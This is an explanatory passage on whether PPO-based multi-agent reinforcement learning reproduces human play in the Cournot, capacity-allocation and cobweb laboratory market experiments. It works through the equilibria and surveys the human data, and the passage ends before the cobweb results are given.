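# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and human play in laboratory market experiments

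## The three market games and the algorithm that learns them

Experimental economists study markets by creating small ones in the laboratory. Volunteers, usually students, play the part of a firm, a producer or a retailer, and are paid according to how well they do. Because the experimenters write the rules, they can calculate an exact theoretical forecast to compare with the results. This is usually the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. *The Classical Experiments on Cournot Oligopoly* traces the first controlled experiments on oligopoly, a market with a handful of sellers, to Hoggatt and then Sauermann and Selten in 1959. Fouraker and Siegel followed in 1963 with a larger set, and researchers still reuse their data. People in these markets often deviate from the equilibrium, and their deviations tend to follow patterns.

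Software agents can now play the same games. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once and affect each other's rewards. If two such agents play each other many thousands of times using the profit function from a 1963 experiment, they will usually settle on some way of playing. It might resemble what people do, in which case learning agents could stand in for people in markets too large or too expensive to run in a laboratory. It might be the equilibrium, in which case the agents can be used to calculate equilibria when the algebra is too hard. Or it might be neither, and result only from the algorithm's settings. Anyone who simulates a new tax or auction rule with learned agents has to know which, because a forecast about ideal players may not hold for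 people.

Researchers already use learning agents in both ways. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) simulates Europe's carbon market with power companies that learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm explained below. It justifies using PPO on the grounds that the algorithm reliably reaches an equilibrium with a reasonable amount of computation, but acknowledges that such a market may have more than one equilibrium. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Ganesh, 2024) starts instead from agent-based modelling, in which a researcher simulates many individuals who each follow a behavioural rule. Economists distrust these models because the modeller writes the rules by hand. Learning replaces those rules with behaviour that follows from a goal, but it also brings back the perfectly rational agent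 that agent-based modellers had set out to escape.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "model". Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that econometricians use it to mean a set of falsifiable restrictions on data, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean a simulator. An agent can pass the engineer's test by earning high profits in a simulated market, but the economist's test requires human data, so Evans and Ganesh chose three games that people had already played in a laboratory: a Cournot oligopoly, a supply-chain ordering game and a cobweb market. All three are small enough to solve by hand or nearly so.

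### Cournot: choosing how much to sell

In a Cournot game the firms sell an identical good. Each firm picks a quantity without seeing what the others pick, and total output then sets one price for everybody. In the Fouraker and Siegel experiments that Evans and Ganesh use, the price follows

price = 2.4 − 0.04 × total output,

production costs nothing, and each firm chooses a whole number from 8 to 32. Sixty-four students played in pairs (a duopoly) and 66 in threes (a triopoly).

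If a firm produces q and its rivals together produce R, its profit is q × (2.4 − 0.04q − 0.04R). Profit changes with q at the rate 2.4 − 0.08q − 0.04R, so it peaks where this rate is zero, at q = 30 − R/2, which is the firm's best reply to its rivals. In a Nash equilibrium, every firm plays its best reply. With two identical firms, R equals q, so q = 30 − q/2 and each firm produces 20. With three, R equals 2q, so q = 30 − q and each firm produces 15.

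The firms' joint profit depends only on total output and peaks at a total of 30. The collusive output, the quantity per firm that maximises joint profit, is therefore 15 for two firms and 10 for three. The price falls to zero at a total of 60, which is 30 per firm with two firms and 20 with three. The general formulas in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) give the same answers. For n firms with no costs and a demand curve of intercept a and slope 1, Nash output is a/(n + 1) and collusive output is a/(2n). Here a is 2.4/0.04 = 60.

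| Benchmark | Two firms: output each | Price | Profit each | Three firms: output each | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 15 | 1.20 | 18 | 10 | 1.20 | 12 |
| Nash | 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 15 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Zero price | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Collusion is more profitable than the equilibrium, but each firm can gain by deviating from it. If both firms in a duopoly produce 15, either can raise its profit from 18 to 20.24 by switching to 22, which cuts the other's profit to 13.8. Nothing prevents this in a single round, but fear of retaliation might when the same firms play many rounds together.

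Profits are also very flat near the top. Against a rival producing 20, a firm that produces 15 or 25 earns 15 where the best possible is 16. A mistake of five units, a quarter of the right answer, costs about 6% of profit. That gives a student little reason to hunt for exactly 20, and it gives a learning algorithm a faint signal to follow. (The restriction to whole numbers also creates a few lopsided near-copies of the equilibrium. A duopoly with one firm at 19 and the other at 21 qualifies, because each of them is then indifferent between its own quantity and 20.)

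### Capacity allocation: ordering more than you need

The supply-chain game has one supplier and two retailers competing for limited stock. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ran it with 30 paid students, paired at random over 30 rounds. The supplier has 90 units. Each retailer can sell up to 50 units and order up to 100. If the two orders add up to more than 90, the supplier divides the stock in proportion to the orders. A retailer makes 5 on each unit it sells and loses 2 on each unit left over, so it can earn at most 250 in a round.

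A retailer wants to receive exactly 50. If it orders x and expects its rival to order y, it expects to receive 90 × x/(x + y). Setting that equal to 50 gives 40x = 50y, or x = 1.25y, so its best reply is to order 25% more than it expects the rival to order, up to the cap of 100.

A retailer that doesn't think strategically orders what it needs, 50. A retailer that expects this from its rival orders 62.5. One that expects 62.5 orders about 78, and one that expects 78 orders about 98. The next step would be 122, but orders are capped at 100. When both order 100, each receives 45 units and earns 225. Neither gains by ordering less, since a retailer that cut its order to 90 would receive about 42.6 units and earn 213. The Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to order 100.

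Two retailers who both ordered 50 would also have received 45 each and earned 225, the same as in equilibrium. Strategic play therefore doesn't change their profits here, whereas in the Cournot duopoly it earns the firms less than collusion would.

Without the cap on orders there would be no equilibrium, because no pair of orders could each be 1.25 times the other. *An equilibrium analysis of linear proportional and uniform allocation* reaches this conclusion for a wider class of such games, and shows that where no equilibrium exists, a retailer can justify any order above its real need, however large. The exact prediction of 100 therefore depends on the upper limit the experimenters chose, which is a reason not to read too much into people's failure to reach it.

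Evans and Ganesh write the proportional split as though it applied to every pair of orders, not only to orders that exceed capacity. Under the rule Chen and colleagues describe, a retailer whose rival orders 40 or less should order 50 and will receive all of it. Under the simplified formula, the best order is 1.25 times the rival's even when the rival orders less than 40. The difference matters little, because successive best responses raise orders to 100 under both versions.

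Ordering 100 is the best reply only to a rival who orders 80 or more. Against a rival who orders 70, the best reply is 87 or 88, and ordering 100 leaves about three units to throw away. The students' most common orders fell between 60 and 80, one or two steps up the chain. A retailer who wanted to make money against those students would have ordered more than they did but less than the equilibrium.

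### Cobweb: forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Farmers decide how many pigs to raise before they know what pork will sell for. If they expect a high price, they raise many, and the oversupply pushes the price down. If they then expect a low price, they raise few, and the price jumps. Economists call this a cobweb market, or a hog cycle.

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2003), in *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, reduced the cobweb market to pure forecasting. Six participants each predicted the next price of an unnamed good, between 0 and 10, for 50 periods. The experimenters told them that they were advising producers and that the price would balance supply and demand, but did not show them the equations or mention that their forecasts affected the price. Each forecast earned 1,300 points minus 260 times the squared error, with a minimum of zero, so an error of more than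 about 2.2 earned nothing.

Behind the screen a computer turned each forecast into a quantity supplied:

supply = tanh(ψ × (forecast − 6)) + 1.

The function tanh draws an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so each producer supplies between 0 and 2 units, and ψ sets how sharply supply reacts to the forecast. Demand is 13.8 − 1.5 × price. Setting demand equal to the supply of all six gives

price = (13.8 − total supply)/1.5 + noise,

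where the noise has mean zero and variance 0.25. (Evans and Ganesh print the same letter for the number of producers and for the midpoint of the supply curve. Both happen to be 6.)

Under rational expectations, the assumption that forecasts are right on average given how the market works, all six forecast a price p* that their own forecasts then bring about. So p* solves

13.8 − 1.5p* = 6 × [tanh(ψ(p* − 6)) + 1].

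The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but the steady state must be slightly below 6, because at that price supply is 6 and demand is only 4.8. It is 5.91 for ψ = 2, the version whose data Evans and Ganesh use. Hommes and colleagues also ran the gentler values 0.5 and 0.22, with steady states at 5.73 and 5.57. In each case the steady state is also a Nash equilibrium of the forecasting game, since a participant who expects the other five to forecast p* can do no better than to forecast p* too. Prices should then equal p* plus the noise, with a variance of 0.25. Excess volatility means a variance above that.

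A market may not reach the steady state. Suppose everyone forecasts naively, expecting tomorrow's price to equal today's, and today's price is slightly above p*. Supply will then exceed its steady-state level by the gap times the slope of the supply curve. To clear the extra supply, tomorrow's price must fall below p* by that amount divided by the steepness of demand. Tomorrow's gap therefore equals today's gap times the ratio of the supply slope to the demand slope, which is negative because demand slopes down. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, each gap is smaller than the last and the price converges to p*. If it is below −1, the gaps grow.

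The supply slope at the steady state is close to 6ψ and the demand slope is −1.5, so the ratio of supply slope to demand slope is roughly −4ψ. The exact values in the three versions are −0.87, −1.96 and −7.75. Only the first market is stable under naive forecasting. With ψ = 2 and no noise, a price of 6.01, which is 0.1 above the steady state, is followed by 5.12, 8.97, 1.20 and 9.20. The price then keeps alternating between 1.20, when everyone supplies the maximum, and 9.20, when nobody supplies anything.

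Slightly less naive rules do much better. A forecaster who moves only a fifth of the way from the old forecast towards the latest price shrinks the gap by a quarter each period even with ψ = 2, although each new shock starts the wobble again. A forecaster who predicts the average of all past prices brings the simulated market close to the steady state within about ten periods. The game is a good test because convergence doesn't require anyone to know the equations, so we can't tell from theory alone whether people will converge. In the laboratory, prices in the most unstable version averaged close to 5.91 but swung much more widely than they would under rational expectations.

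### How PPO learns a game

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a simpler replacement for earlier methods that were either unstable or awkward to program. The Cournot duopoly is a convenient game for observing how PPO works.

The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In PPO, a neural network represents the policy. Its input is whatever the agent can observe, perhaps last round's price. It outputs one number for each possible action, so 25 numbers for the quantities 8 to 32, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities. Evans and Ganesh use a network with two inner layers of 64 units. Before training, the probabilities are roughly even, so the firm chooses its quantity more or less at random.

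Next, the agent plays a batch of simulated rounds, drawing quantities from its current probabilities. It stores what it observed, what it did, how likely that action was and what it earned.

PPO then needs to judge which actions were good. Whether a profit of 16 is good depends on what the firm would normally earn, so PPO trains a second estimator, the value function, to predict how much reward normally follows a given situation. The advantage of an action is the reward that followed it, with later rewards counting for less, minus that prediction. If the value function predicts 15 for a round, the advantage is +1 if the firm earned 16 by producing 20, and −3 if the firm earned 12 by producing 30.

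The obvious move now is to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Trouble starts when the algorithm pushes too hard on one batch. The batch came from the old policy, and the further the new policy moves away, the less the old evidence applies. PPO's answer is to compute the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and then maximise the average of

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage),

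where "clip" means that any ratio below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 counts as 1.2. Say the firm chose 20 with probability 0.10 and the advantage was positive. Raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing. For an action with negative advantage the benefit stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum handles moves in the wrong direction. If the update has somehow made a bad action more likely, the full penalty stays in force however far the ratio has gone, so there is always pressure to undo the mistake.

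The clip removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it is not a hard limit. It also restarts with each batch. After several passes over the data, PPO discards the batch and measures the next changes from the updated policy. An action whose probability began at 4% and was multiplied by 1.2 at each update would reach about 89% after seventeen updates. Evans and Ganesh run 500 training iterations, so an agent can still end up choosing one action almost every time, even though each step is small.

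The objective has two more terms. One trains the value function. The other, an entropy bonus, gives the agent a small reward for keeping its action probabilities spread out, so that it keeps trying different actions. The bonus can leave some randomness in the finished policy, and this randomness is unrelated to human hesitation.

The clip made a large difference. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with the clip at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method with no clip or other penalty averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because it did very badly on one task. This is good evidence that PPO trains stably when one agent faces a fixed environment, but a market game has no fixed environment. Rawat also warns that these algorithms are sensitive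 to their settings and can stop at a poor policy without any sign that something went wrong.

PPO's objective contains no term for equilibrium or for matching human behavior, so its link to equilibrium is indirect. If every agent has stopped improving and has also found the best policy against the others, then no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

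### Several agents learning at once

The simplest way to use PPO in a market is to give each firm its own copy and let it treat the other firms as part of its environment. This is independent learning, or independent PPO. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) contrasts it with the main alternative, parameter sharing, in which agents of the same type all use one network. Sharing trains that network on all of those agents' experience, as in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), so it learns more from each simulated round. Evans and Ganesh's method shares one network and gives it each agent's identity as an input, so agents can still behave differently. Sharing a network does not by itself make firms collude, because each firm's advantage is still calculated from its own profit.

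In both arrangements, the learners face a changing environment. Suppose a Cournot firm produces 20 in every round while its rival, still learning, comes down from 32 to 20. The price rises from 0.32 to 0.80 and the first firm's profit from 6.4 to 16, though its own output hasn't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that an agent's expected return can change while its policy and the rules of the game stay fixed, because the other agents update their policies. This is called non-stationarity. The usual proofs that reinforcement learning converges no longer apply, because they assume an environment with fixed probabilities. According to the overview in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, although they often do well enough in practice.

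How much this matters depends on the game, as the Cournot market shows. An untrained firm that picks uniformly between 8 and 32 produces 20 on average. In a duopoly the best reply to an average of 20 is 20, so the equilibrium quantity is already the most profitable choice against an untrained rival. With three firms, each faces rivals who together produce about 40, and the best reply to 40 is 10. If all three jumped to 10 at once, rivals' output would drop to 20 and the best reply would rise to 20, so the market would alternate between 10 and 20 and never reach the equilibrium of 15. Firms that move only part of the way each time do reach 15. This is the cobweb problem again, and PPO's limited steps help for the same reason that cautious forecasting does.

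There is some evidence that PPO performs better than theory would suggest. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on cooperative battles in a video game and found that it matched or beat methods built for teams. They suggest that independent PPO may be robust to some forms of non-stationarity. The result carries over to markets only in part, because rival firms don't share a goal as teammates do.

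What an agent learns also depends on whom it trains against. In the capacity allocation game, two agents that train against each other are pushed towards orders of 100, while an agent that trained against the students would do best with orders in the high 80s. Evans and Ganesh make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but the best reply to someone who always plays scissors is to always play rock, and an agent that never met such a player in training would not have learned to exploit one.

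### What it would mean to reproduce human play

When researchers report that an agent does or doesn't behave like people, they may be comparing quite different things.

The weakest comparison is between averages, because a firm that chooses at random between 8 and 32 produces 20 on average, which is exactly the duopoly equilibrium. Hommes and colleagues therefore test the mean, variance and predictability of prices separately. In the unstable cobweb markets, the mean price was close to the rational expectations prediction, but the variance was far from it.

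Comparing the whole spread of choices is a more demanding test. Evans and Ganesh do this by measuring the error between the choices an agent predicts and the choices people made. In the duopoly, people chose the equilibrium quantity of 20 most often, but in no more than a fifth of decisions, so an agent that always picks 20 matches the most common choice but misses the rest. Even a perfect match on the spread doesn't show how individuals behave, because the same spread could come from people who each vary a lot from round to round or from people who are each consistent but differ from one another. Chen and colleagues favour an account of the first sort, quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

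Gates and Westcott, in *Extended Optima and Equilibria for Continuous Games*, went back to the Fouraker and Siegel experiments and argued that the traditional benchmarks, including Cournot's, do poorly at explaining the course of play as a whole. Short experiments can also miss later changes in play. In a long experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, subjects looked very competitive for 50 periods and then drifted over 1,200 periods to nearly collusive output. In a simulated pricing game in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), markets made up only of reinforcement learners and similar trial-and-error algorithms took a median of about 640,000 periods to settle, while students in the cobweb experiment had 50. An algorithm that ends up where people do may not get there the same way, so its learning curve should not be expected to match theirs round by round.

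Strategy is harder to observe than any of these. A strategy is a rule that maps what has happened so far to what to do next, and very different rules can produce identical records. Two firms that both produce 15 in every round might be following a fixed habit, or each might be ready to sharply raise output as soon as the other cheats. Only a deviation would show which. The strategies an agent can learn also depend on what it can observe, since an agent that cannot see past rounds cannot punish a rival for cheating. Random pairing in the capacity allocation game removes most of the incentive to punish, which makes its data cleaner for studying one-shot reasoning but useless for studying collusion.

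The most useful sense, and the least often tested, is whether an agent responds to a changed rule as people do. If the supplier's capacity is cut from 90 to 80, the best reply rises from 1.25 to about 1.67 times the rival's order, and the chain becomes 50, 83, 100. The equilibrium is still 100, so an agent that plays the equilibrium does not change its order. A person who reasons one step ahead goes from about 62 to 83. The model in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games*, which assumes retailers with different levels of strategic reasoning, likewise predicts larger orders as capacity shrinks. An agent that had only memorised the students' orders would keep ordering 60 to 80. All three could be judged against the data from the 90-unit game, but finding out which of them has captured how people choose requires a second experiment with the new capacity and new subjects.

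## What people do in these games

Fouraker and Siegel ran their Cournot markets under two information rules, and students behaved differently under each. Every student had a printed table of profits for the available quantities but did not see the formula behind it. With incomplete information, the table listed only the student's own profit. With complete information, it also listed the profit of the competing firm or firms. Each pair or trio stayed together for 25 rounds, the first three for practice, and chose quantities without talking. Students kept the money they made, which at the duopoly equilibrium was 16 cents each per round. No student took part in more than one of the four experiments.

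Fouraker and Siegel used the 21st paid round to indicate where a market had settled. The results below come from two later reanalyses, by Gates and Westcott and by Holt (1982), in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*.

| Firms | Rivals' profit shown? | Markets | Nash total | Total output late in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 16 | 40 | Consistent with Nash in 14 of 16 markets |
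| 2 | Yes | 16 | 40 | Scattered fairly evenly from 30 to 60 |
| 3 | No | 11 | 45 | Some preference for Nash |
| 3 | Yes | 11 | 45 | From 40 to 70, with a median of 58 |

Students came closest to the equilibrium when they knew least about each other. Gates and Westcott have a plausible explanation. A student who can't see the rival's profit can do little except pick the best reply to the rival's last quantity, and in a duopoly that habit leads each student to produce 20. A student who can see that profit may start to think about cooperating or making threats.

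The late totals in the eleven fully informed triopolies were 40, 44, 46, 47, 51, 58, 59, 59, 62, 63 and 70. Five of these were close to the Nash total of 45, and the other six were close to or above 60, where the price reaches zero. The three above 60 were losing money. None was close to the collusive total of 30. At the median, each firm earned about 2 cents a round, against 9 in equilibrium.

The cap of 32 on each firm's output may partly explain why three informed firms competed so much harder than two. Holt points out that in the duopoly any quantity below 28 guaranteed a profit, whatever the rival did. If both firms were earning nothing at 30 each, either could cut its output to 15 and be sure of at least 7.5 cents. A firm in a triopoly had no such guarantee, because its two rivals could produce 64 between them. Holt also suspects that the instructions may have steered students away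 from the zero-profit outcome by warning that poor choices would bring "small or no profit".

Gates and Westcott tried to explain the whole course of play, including the scatter, with the idea that firms discipline each other. Suppose both firms in a duopoly produce 16 and earn 17.9 cents. If one goes up to 17, its profit rises to 18.4 and its rival's falls to 17.3. The rival can respond by going up to 18, which raises its own profit to 18.0, slightly more than at the start, and leaves the firm that moved first with only 17.0. When each firm can punish the other in this way, neither has much reason to move, even though the pair is not in a Nash equilibrium. Gates and Westcott found two zones of the duopoly where this holds, one between the collusive outputs and the Nash equilibrium and the other between the Nash equilibrium and a price of zero.

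If students had chosen at random, 41% of the pairs' choices would have fallen outside the two zones. With complete information, 5 of the 16 pairs were outside in the first round, and an average of about 15% were outside over all 25 rounds. Students drifted into the zones, but this is weak support for the theory because the zones cover more than half of all possible outcomes. The triopoly version is even less restrictive, since the theory permits all but 69 of the 7,991 combinations with a total between 30 and 60.

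### What a mistake costs

Evans and Ganesh combine the two information conditions, following *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*, an earlier reanalysis. It found that players in these Cournot markets adapt to past play, but found no significant evidence that they change how many steps ahead they reason. Players choose the Nash output in at most a fifth of decisions in the combined data. However, those data mix duopolies that mostly settled near equilibrium with duopolies whose outcomes ranged from collusion to zero profit, so the spread of choices partly reflects this mixture rather than how a typical student plays.

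The cost of a small mistake in the Cournot game follows a simple formula. When the other firms' output is fixed, a firm that misses its best reply loses

0.04 × (size of the miss)² cents.

Missing by one unit costs a twenty-fifth of a cent, and missing by five costs one cent. A student who chose 15 in all 22 paid rounds against a rival at 20 would have earned $3.30 instead of $3.52.

Fouraker and Siegel rounded profits to the nearest half-penny in the printed table, which hid small differences. Against a rival at 20, every quantity from 18 to 22 gives a rounded profit of 16 cents. Holt noticed that the rounding also created a second symmetric equilibrium, which Holt puts at 22 each in the duopoly and 16 each in the triopoly. Rounding the profit formula directly gives 21 for the duopoly, so the printed table may have differed slightly from the formula. A student who chose 21 or 22 may not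 have been making a mistake according to the printed table.

A firm can give up very little profit and change its rival's profit by several times as much. If both firms produce 20 and one moves to 25, it loses one cent and its rival loses four. If it moves to 15 instead, it loses one cent and its rival gains four. So a student who feels even slightly spiteful or generous can act on it cheaply.

In Holt's duopoly experiments, some students gave up a little profit to reduce their rival's. The collusive output was 6 units each and the Nash output was 8. In one version, 12 students faced a new rival every round, which removed the incentive to cooperate. By the seventh round two thirds of them were choosing 9, and in the tenth and last round 7 of the 12 chose 8. A student who had been choosing 9 explained that it cost only one cent and "keeps the other firm's profits down". Beating the rival can't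 have been any student's only aim, since that would have meant choosing 12.

When Holt kept pairs together, with a one-in-six chance of stopping after each round from the seventh onwards, the results were more varied. Some of the 12 pairs settled at the collusive 6 each and a few fought, but the final total was typically between 14 and 16, where 16 is the Nash total. Pairs of strangers never colluded in the later rounds. Whether the same people meet again evidently matters a lot, and it differs across the three experiments that Evans and Ganesh use, since the Cournot and cobweb groups stayed together but the capacity allocation pairs did not.

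### The peaks at 15, 20 and 25

Small errors should produce a smooth hump around the Nash quantity. The human data have spikes on top of the hump, at 15 and 25 in the duopoly and at 20 in the triopoly. Evans and Ganesh attribute these to a taste for round numbers, a known habit in human judgment. They see no particular reason for 15 to be so popular based on expected profit alone.

Two of the three unexplained spikes fall exactly on a firm's equal share of a benchmark total that Fouraker and Siegel had set before anyone looked at the data. They compared their results with three benchmarks, which they called Cournot, Pareto and competitive. The Pareto benchmark covers any outputs that maximise joint profit, which total 30. The competitive benchmark covers outputs that drive profit to zero, which total 60. The spike at 15 in the duopoly is an equal share of the Pareto total, and the spike at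 20 in the triopoly is an equal share of the competitive total.

The spike at 25 cannot be explained this way, because 25 is not one player's share of any benchmark. A wish to hurt the rival could explain why a student would go above 20, but not why they would choose 25 rather than 24 or 26. So a preference for round numbers explains all three spikes with one assumption, while collusion and rivalry explain only two.

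A taste for round numbers should show up whether or not students can see the rival's profit, whereas deliberate collusion should be easier when they can, so comparing the two conditions can help tell them apart. Gates and Westcott drew circles of growing size around the equilibrium pair (20, 20), left out every outcome in which a firm chose exactly 20, and compared the number of remaining outcomes outside their two zones with the number expected by chance. With complete information, the ratio of actual to expected outcomes fell from 0.98 to 0.65 once the circle included (15, 15). With incomplete information, it did not fall at that point (1.08 before, 1.11 after). This pattern is consistent with some informed pairs colluding at 15 each, but it is only suggestive, because (25, 25) enters the circle at the same point. The ratio under incomplete information also falls, from 0.97 to 0.83, once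 Gates and Westcott drop one pair that behaved oddly.

My best guess is that both are at work, but the experiment can't settle it because every benchmark in the game (10, 15, 20 and 30) is a multiple of five. Even the popularity of 20 in the duopoly, which everybody counts as support for the Nash prediction, may be partly due to its roundness. A new experiment could separate the two explanations by raising the intercept of the demand curve from 60 to 72. Nash output would then be 24 with two firms and 18 with three, and collusive output would be 18 and 12. If choices still clustered at 15, 20 and 25, round numbers would be the explanation. Holt's duopoly is weak evidence for the benchmarks, since students did find them at 6 and 8, but among such small numbers only 10 is especially round.

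The answer matters when comparing people with software. An agent trained by PPO can learn that 15 is a profitable quantity for two firms to share, but it cannot learn that 15 is a round number, because it receives the 25 quantities only as a list of options.

### More firms and more rounds

*An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot* (Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki, 2023) summarises experiments on how the number of firms affects behaviour. In a 25-round experiment by Huck and co-authors (2004), firms saw only the price and total output after each round. Some duopolies colluded. Markets with three firms came close to the Nash equilibrium, and those with four or more never colluded and typically produced more than the equilibrium quantity. Oechssler and co-authors later found the same pattern over 1,200 rounds.

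Arifovic and colleagues then ran their own markets, with 117 students in 40 groups of two, three or four firms, for 100 rounds. The students used an on-screen calculator to try out quantities about three times a round. Some groups saw only the price and the total quantity, and the quantities they produced centred on the Nash equilibrium. Others also saw what each rival produced and earned, which made very competitive outcomes significantly more common with three and four firms, but not with two. Similarly, in Fouraker and Siegel's markets, showing students their rivals' profits moved play away from equilibrium and, with three firms, towards a price of zero.

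The evidence on the number of firms is less convincing. How often groups reached collusive outcomes did not differ significantly between two, three and four firms. A regression on prices did show less collusion in larger markets, but it treated 4,000 market-rounds as separate observations when there were only 40 markets, so its standard errors are too small. Differences among the students may also have affected the results. Groups that scored higher on a short test of abstract reasoning tended to produce less, and the trios with full feedback, who happened to have the highest scores, colluded more often than the pairs with full feedback.

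Twenty-five rounds, or even 100, may also be too few. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had 72 students each play 1,200 four-second rounds, half of them in pairs and half in threes. The students changed groups every 400 rounds. They knew that everyone had the same, unchanging profit function, but not what it was, and after each round they saw every firm's quantity and profit on a graph. The price was 120 divided by total output, each unit cost 10 to make, and everyone received an extra 10 points a round.

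| Median output per firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-profit benchmark | 6 | 4 |
| Nash benchmark | 3 | 2.67 |
| Collusive benchmark | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

In the first 50 rounds, people produced more than the Nash level, and earlier experimenters, who stopped there, concluded that people are more competitive than Nash. Output then fell below the Nash level without levelling off there. By the last 400 rounds the typical duopoly was close to perfect collusion. The mean, 1.34, was higher than the median because a minority of pairs went on competing. Triopolies' output fell well below Nash, but as a group they never reached full collusion.

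Friedman and colleagues trace the change to two simple habits. Early on, students copied whoever had earned most. In a Cournot market all firms sell at the same price, so the firm that earns most is the one that produces most. Suppose one firm produces 2 and the other 4. The price is 20, and they earn 30 and 50. If the smaller firm copies the larger one, the price falls to 15 and both earn 30, so the smaller firm earns no more than before and the larger one earns 20 less.

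Later the students stopped copying the highest producer and matched the other firms' average output, whatever it earned. In the first 50 rounds, duopolists closed an estimated 59% of the gap to the highest producer and showed no measurable tendency to match regardless of profit. In the last 50 rounds, they closed an estimated 32% of the gap to the average, and their tendency to copy the highest producer was no longer statistically significant. Matching changes the incentives. If two firms each produce 4 and earn 30, and one cuts to 3 and the other follows, both earn 40. If a firm raises its output to cheat, its rival soon does the same. Friedman and colleagues also found that students tended to keep moving in a direction that had just raised their profit, which helped pairs lower their output together.

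These players colluded without understanding the equilibrium, whereas colluding firms in textbook game theory understand it and threaten to return to it. At the end of some sessions, Friedman and colleagues paid students 50 cents for each correct answer to questions about which of two quantities would earn more. All 12 duopolists knew that cheating on a collusive partner earns more. None knew that, against a rival producing the Nash quantity of 3, producing 3 earns more than producing 6. They thought producing more was better, even though most of their markets had learned to produce almost nothing.

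With practice, pairs in the duopolies colluded for longer and recovered faster from breakdowns. Uninterrupted collusion lasted an average of 24 rounds in the first block of 400, 139 in the second and 174 in the third. After a breakdown, pairs took an average of 68 rounds to resume colluding in the first block and 14 in the last. Collusion also tended to collapse just before the end of a block, so students knew when they could cheat safely.

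The number of rounds seems to matter more than the time available for thinking. Fifty rounds took these students a little over three minutes and took students in earlier studies more than an hour, yet by then both groups were playing much alike. Fouraker and Siegel's students had 25 rounds, and we don't know where they would have ended up with 1,200. They had linear demand and a printed profit table, so their markets could have developed differently. But their choices show how people begin to play a Cournot game, so comparing them with a fully trained agent means comparing beginners with an experienced player.

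### Ordering scarce stock

In Chen and colleagues' capacity allocation experiment, students mostly ordered between 60 and 80 units. They exaggerated their needs, but by much less than in equilibrium, where they would order 100.

Collusion can't be the reason. When the two orders total more than the supplier's 90 units, each unit one retailer gains is a unit the other loses, so the pair can't gain by both ordering less. Partners also changed every round.

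Cheap mistakes don't explain it well either. The table gives a retailer's profit in one round, out of a possible 250.

| Own order | Rival orders 60 | Rival orders 70 | Rival orders 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 225 | 208 | 193 | 209 |
| 70 | 242 | 225 | 210 | 226 |
| 80 | 247 | 240 | 225 | 237 |
| 90 | 242 | 249 | 238 | 243 |
| 100 | 238 | 244 | 250 | 244 |

Ordering too little is a worse mistake than ordering too much, because a unit short costs more than a unit left over. A student who doesn't know which of these three rivals will turn up does equally well by ordering 90 or 100, but makes about 14% less profit by ordering 60. In the Cournot duopoly, a five-unit error in either direction cost 6% of profit. When students erred in this game, they mostly ordered too little.

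Limited foresight is a better explanation. A student who orders 70 may expect others to order their true need or a little more, and so see no reason to order 100. Chen and colleagues report that retailers became more rational with repetition but might never reach the perfect rationality that the Nash equilibrium assumes. More rational retailers should order more in this game. Chen and colleagues favour a model with noisy choices and uncertainty about the partner, which they report fits their data better than several other behavioural theories.

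The model in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* predicts that a retailer's profits rise and then fall as it reasons more deeply. The column for a rival who orders 70 shows this pattern, because a retailer who reasons all the way to an order of 100 against an average student ends up with unsold stock. The fall is small, though, and disappears against a rival who orders 80.

Chen and Zhao (2015) found evidence against the possibility that students just dislike asking for more than they need. In *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, retailers ordered without knowing exactly how much they would be able to sell, and their orders were less truthful than Nash theory predicts. Simple honesty should have made them more truthful. Noise or limited reasoning could explain both why people inflate their orders when the equilibrium is to order truthfully and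 why they order less than the equilibrium when it involves extreme inflation.

### Forecasting prices

Hommes and colleagues ran the cobweb game with 108 participants, mostly undergraduates in economics, chemistry and psychology, in 18 markets of six. Each group stayed together for all 50 periods. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts in a graph and a list, but did not learn that anyone else was in their market. They earned 26 guilders (about 12 euros) on average for a session of about 75 minutes.

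The three versions of the market differ in the ratio of supply slope to demand slope, and only the stable version would converge under naive forecasting. Six groups played each version, and every market received the same 50 random shocks. The ranges below run from the lowest group to the highest.

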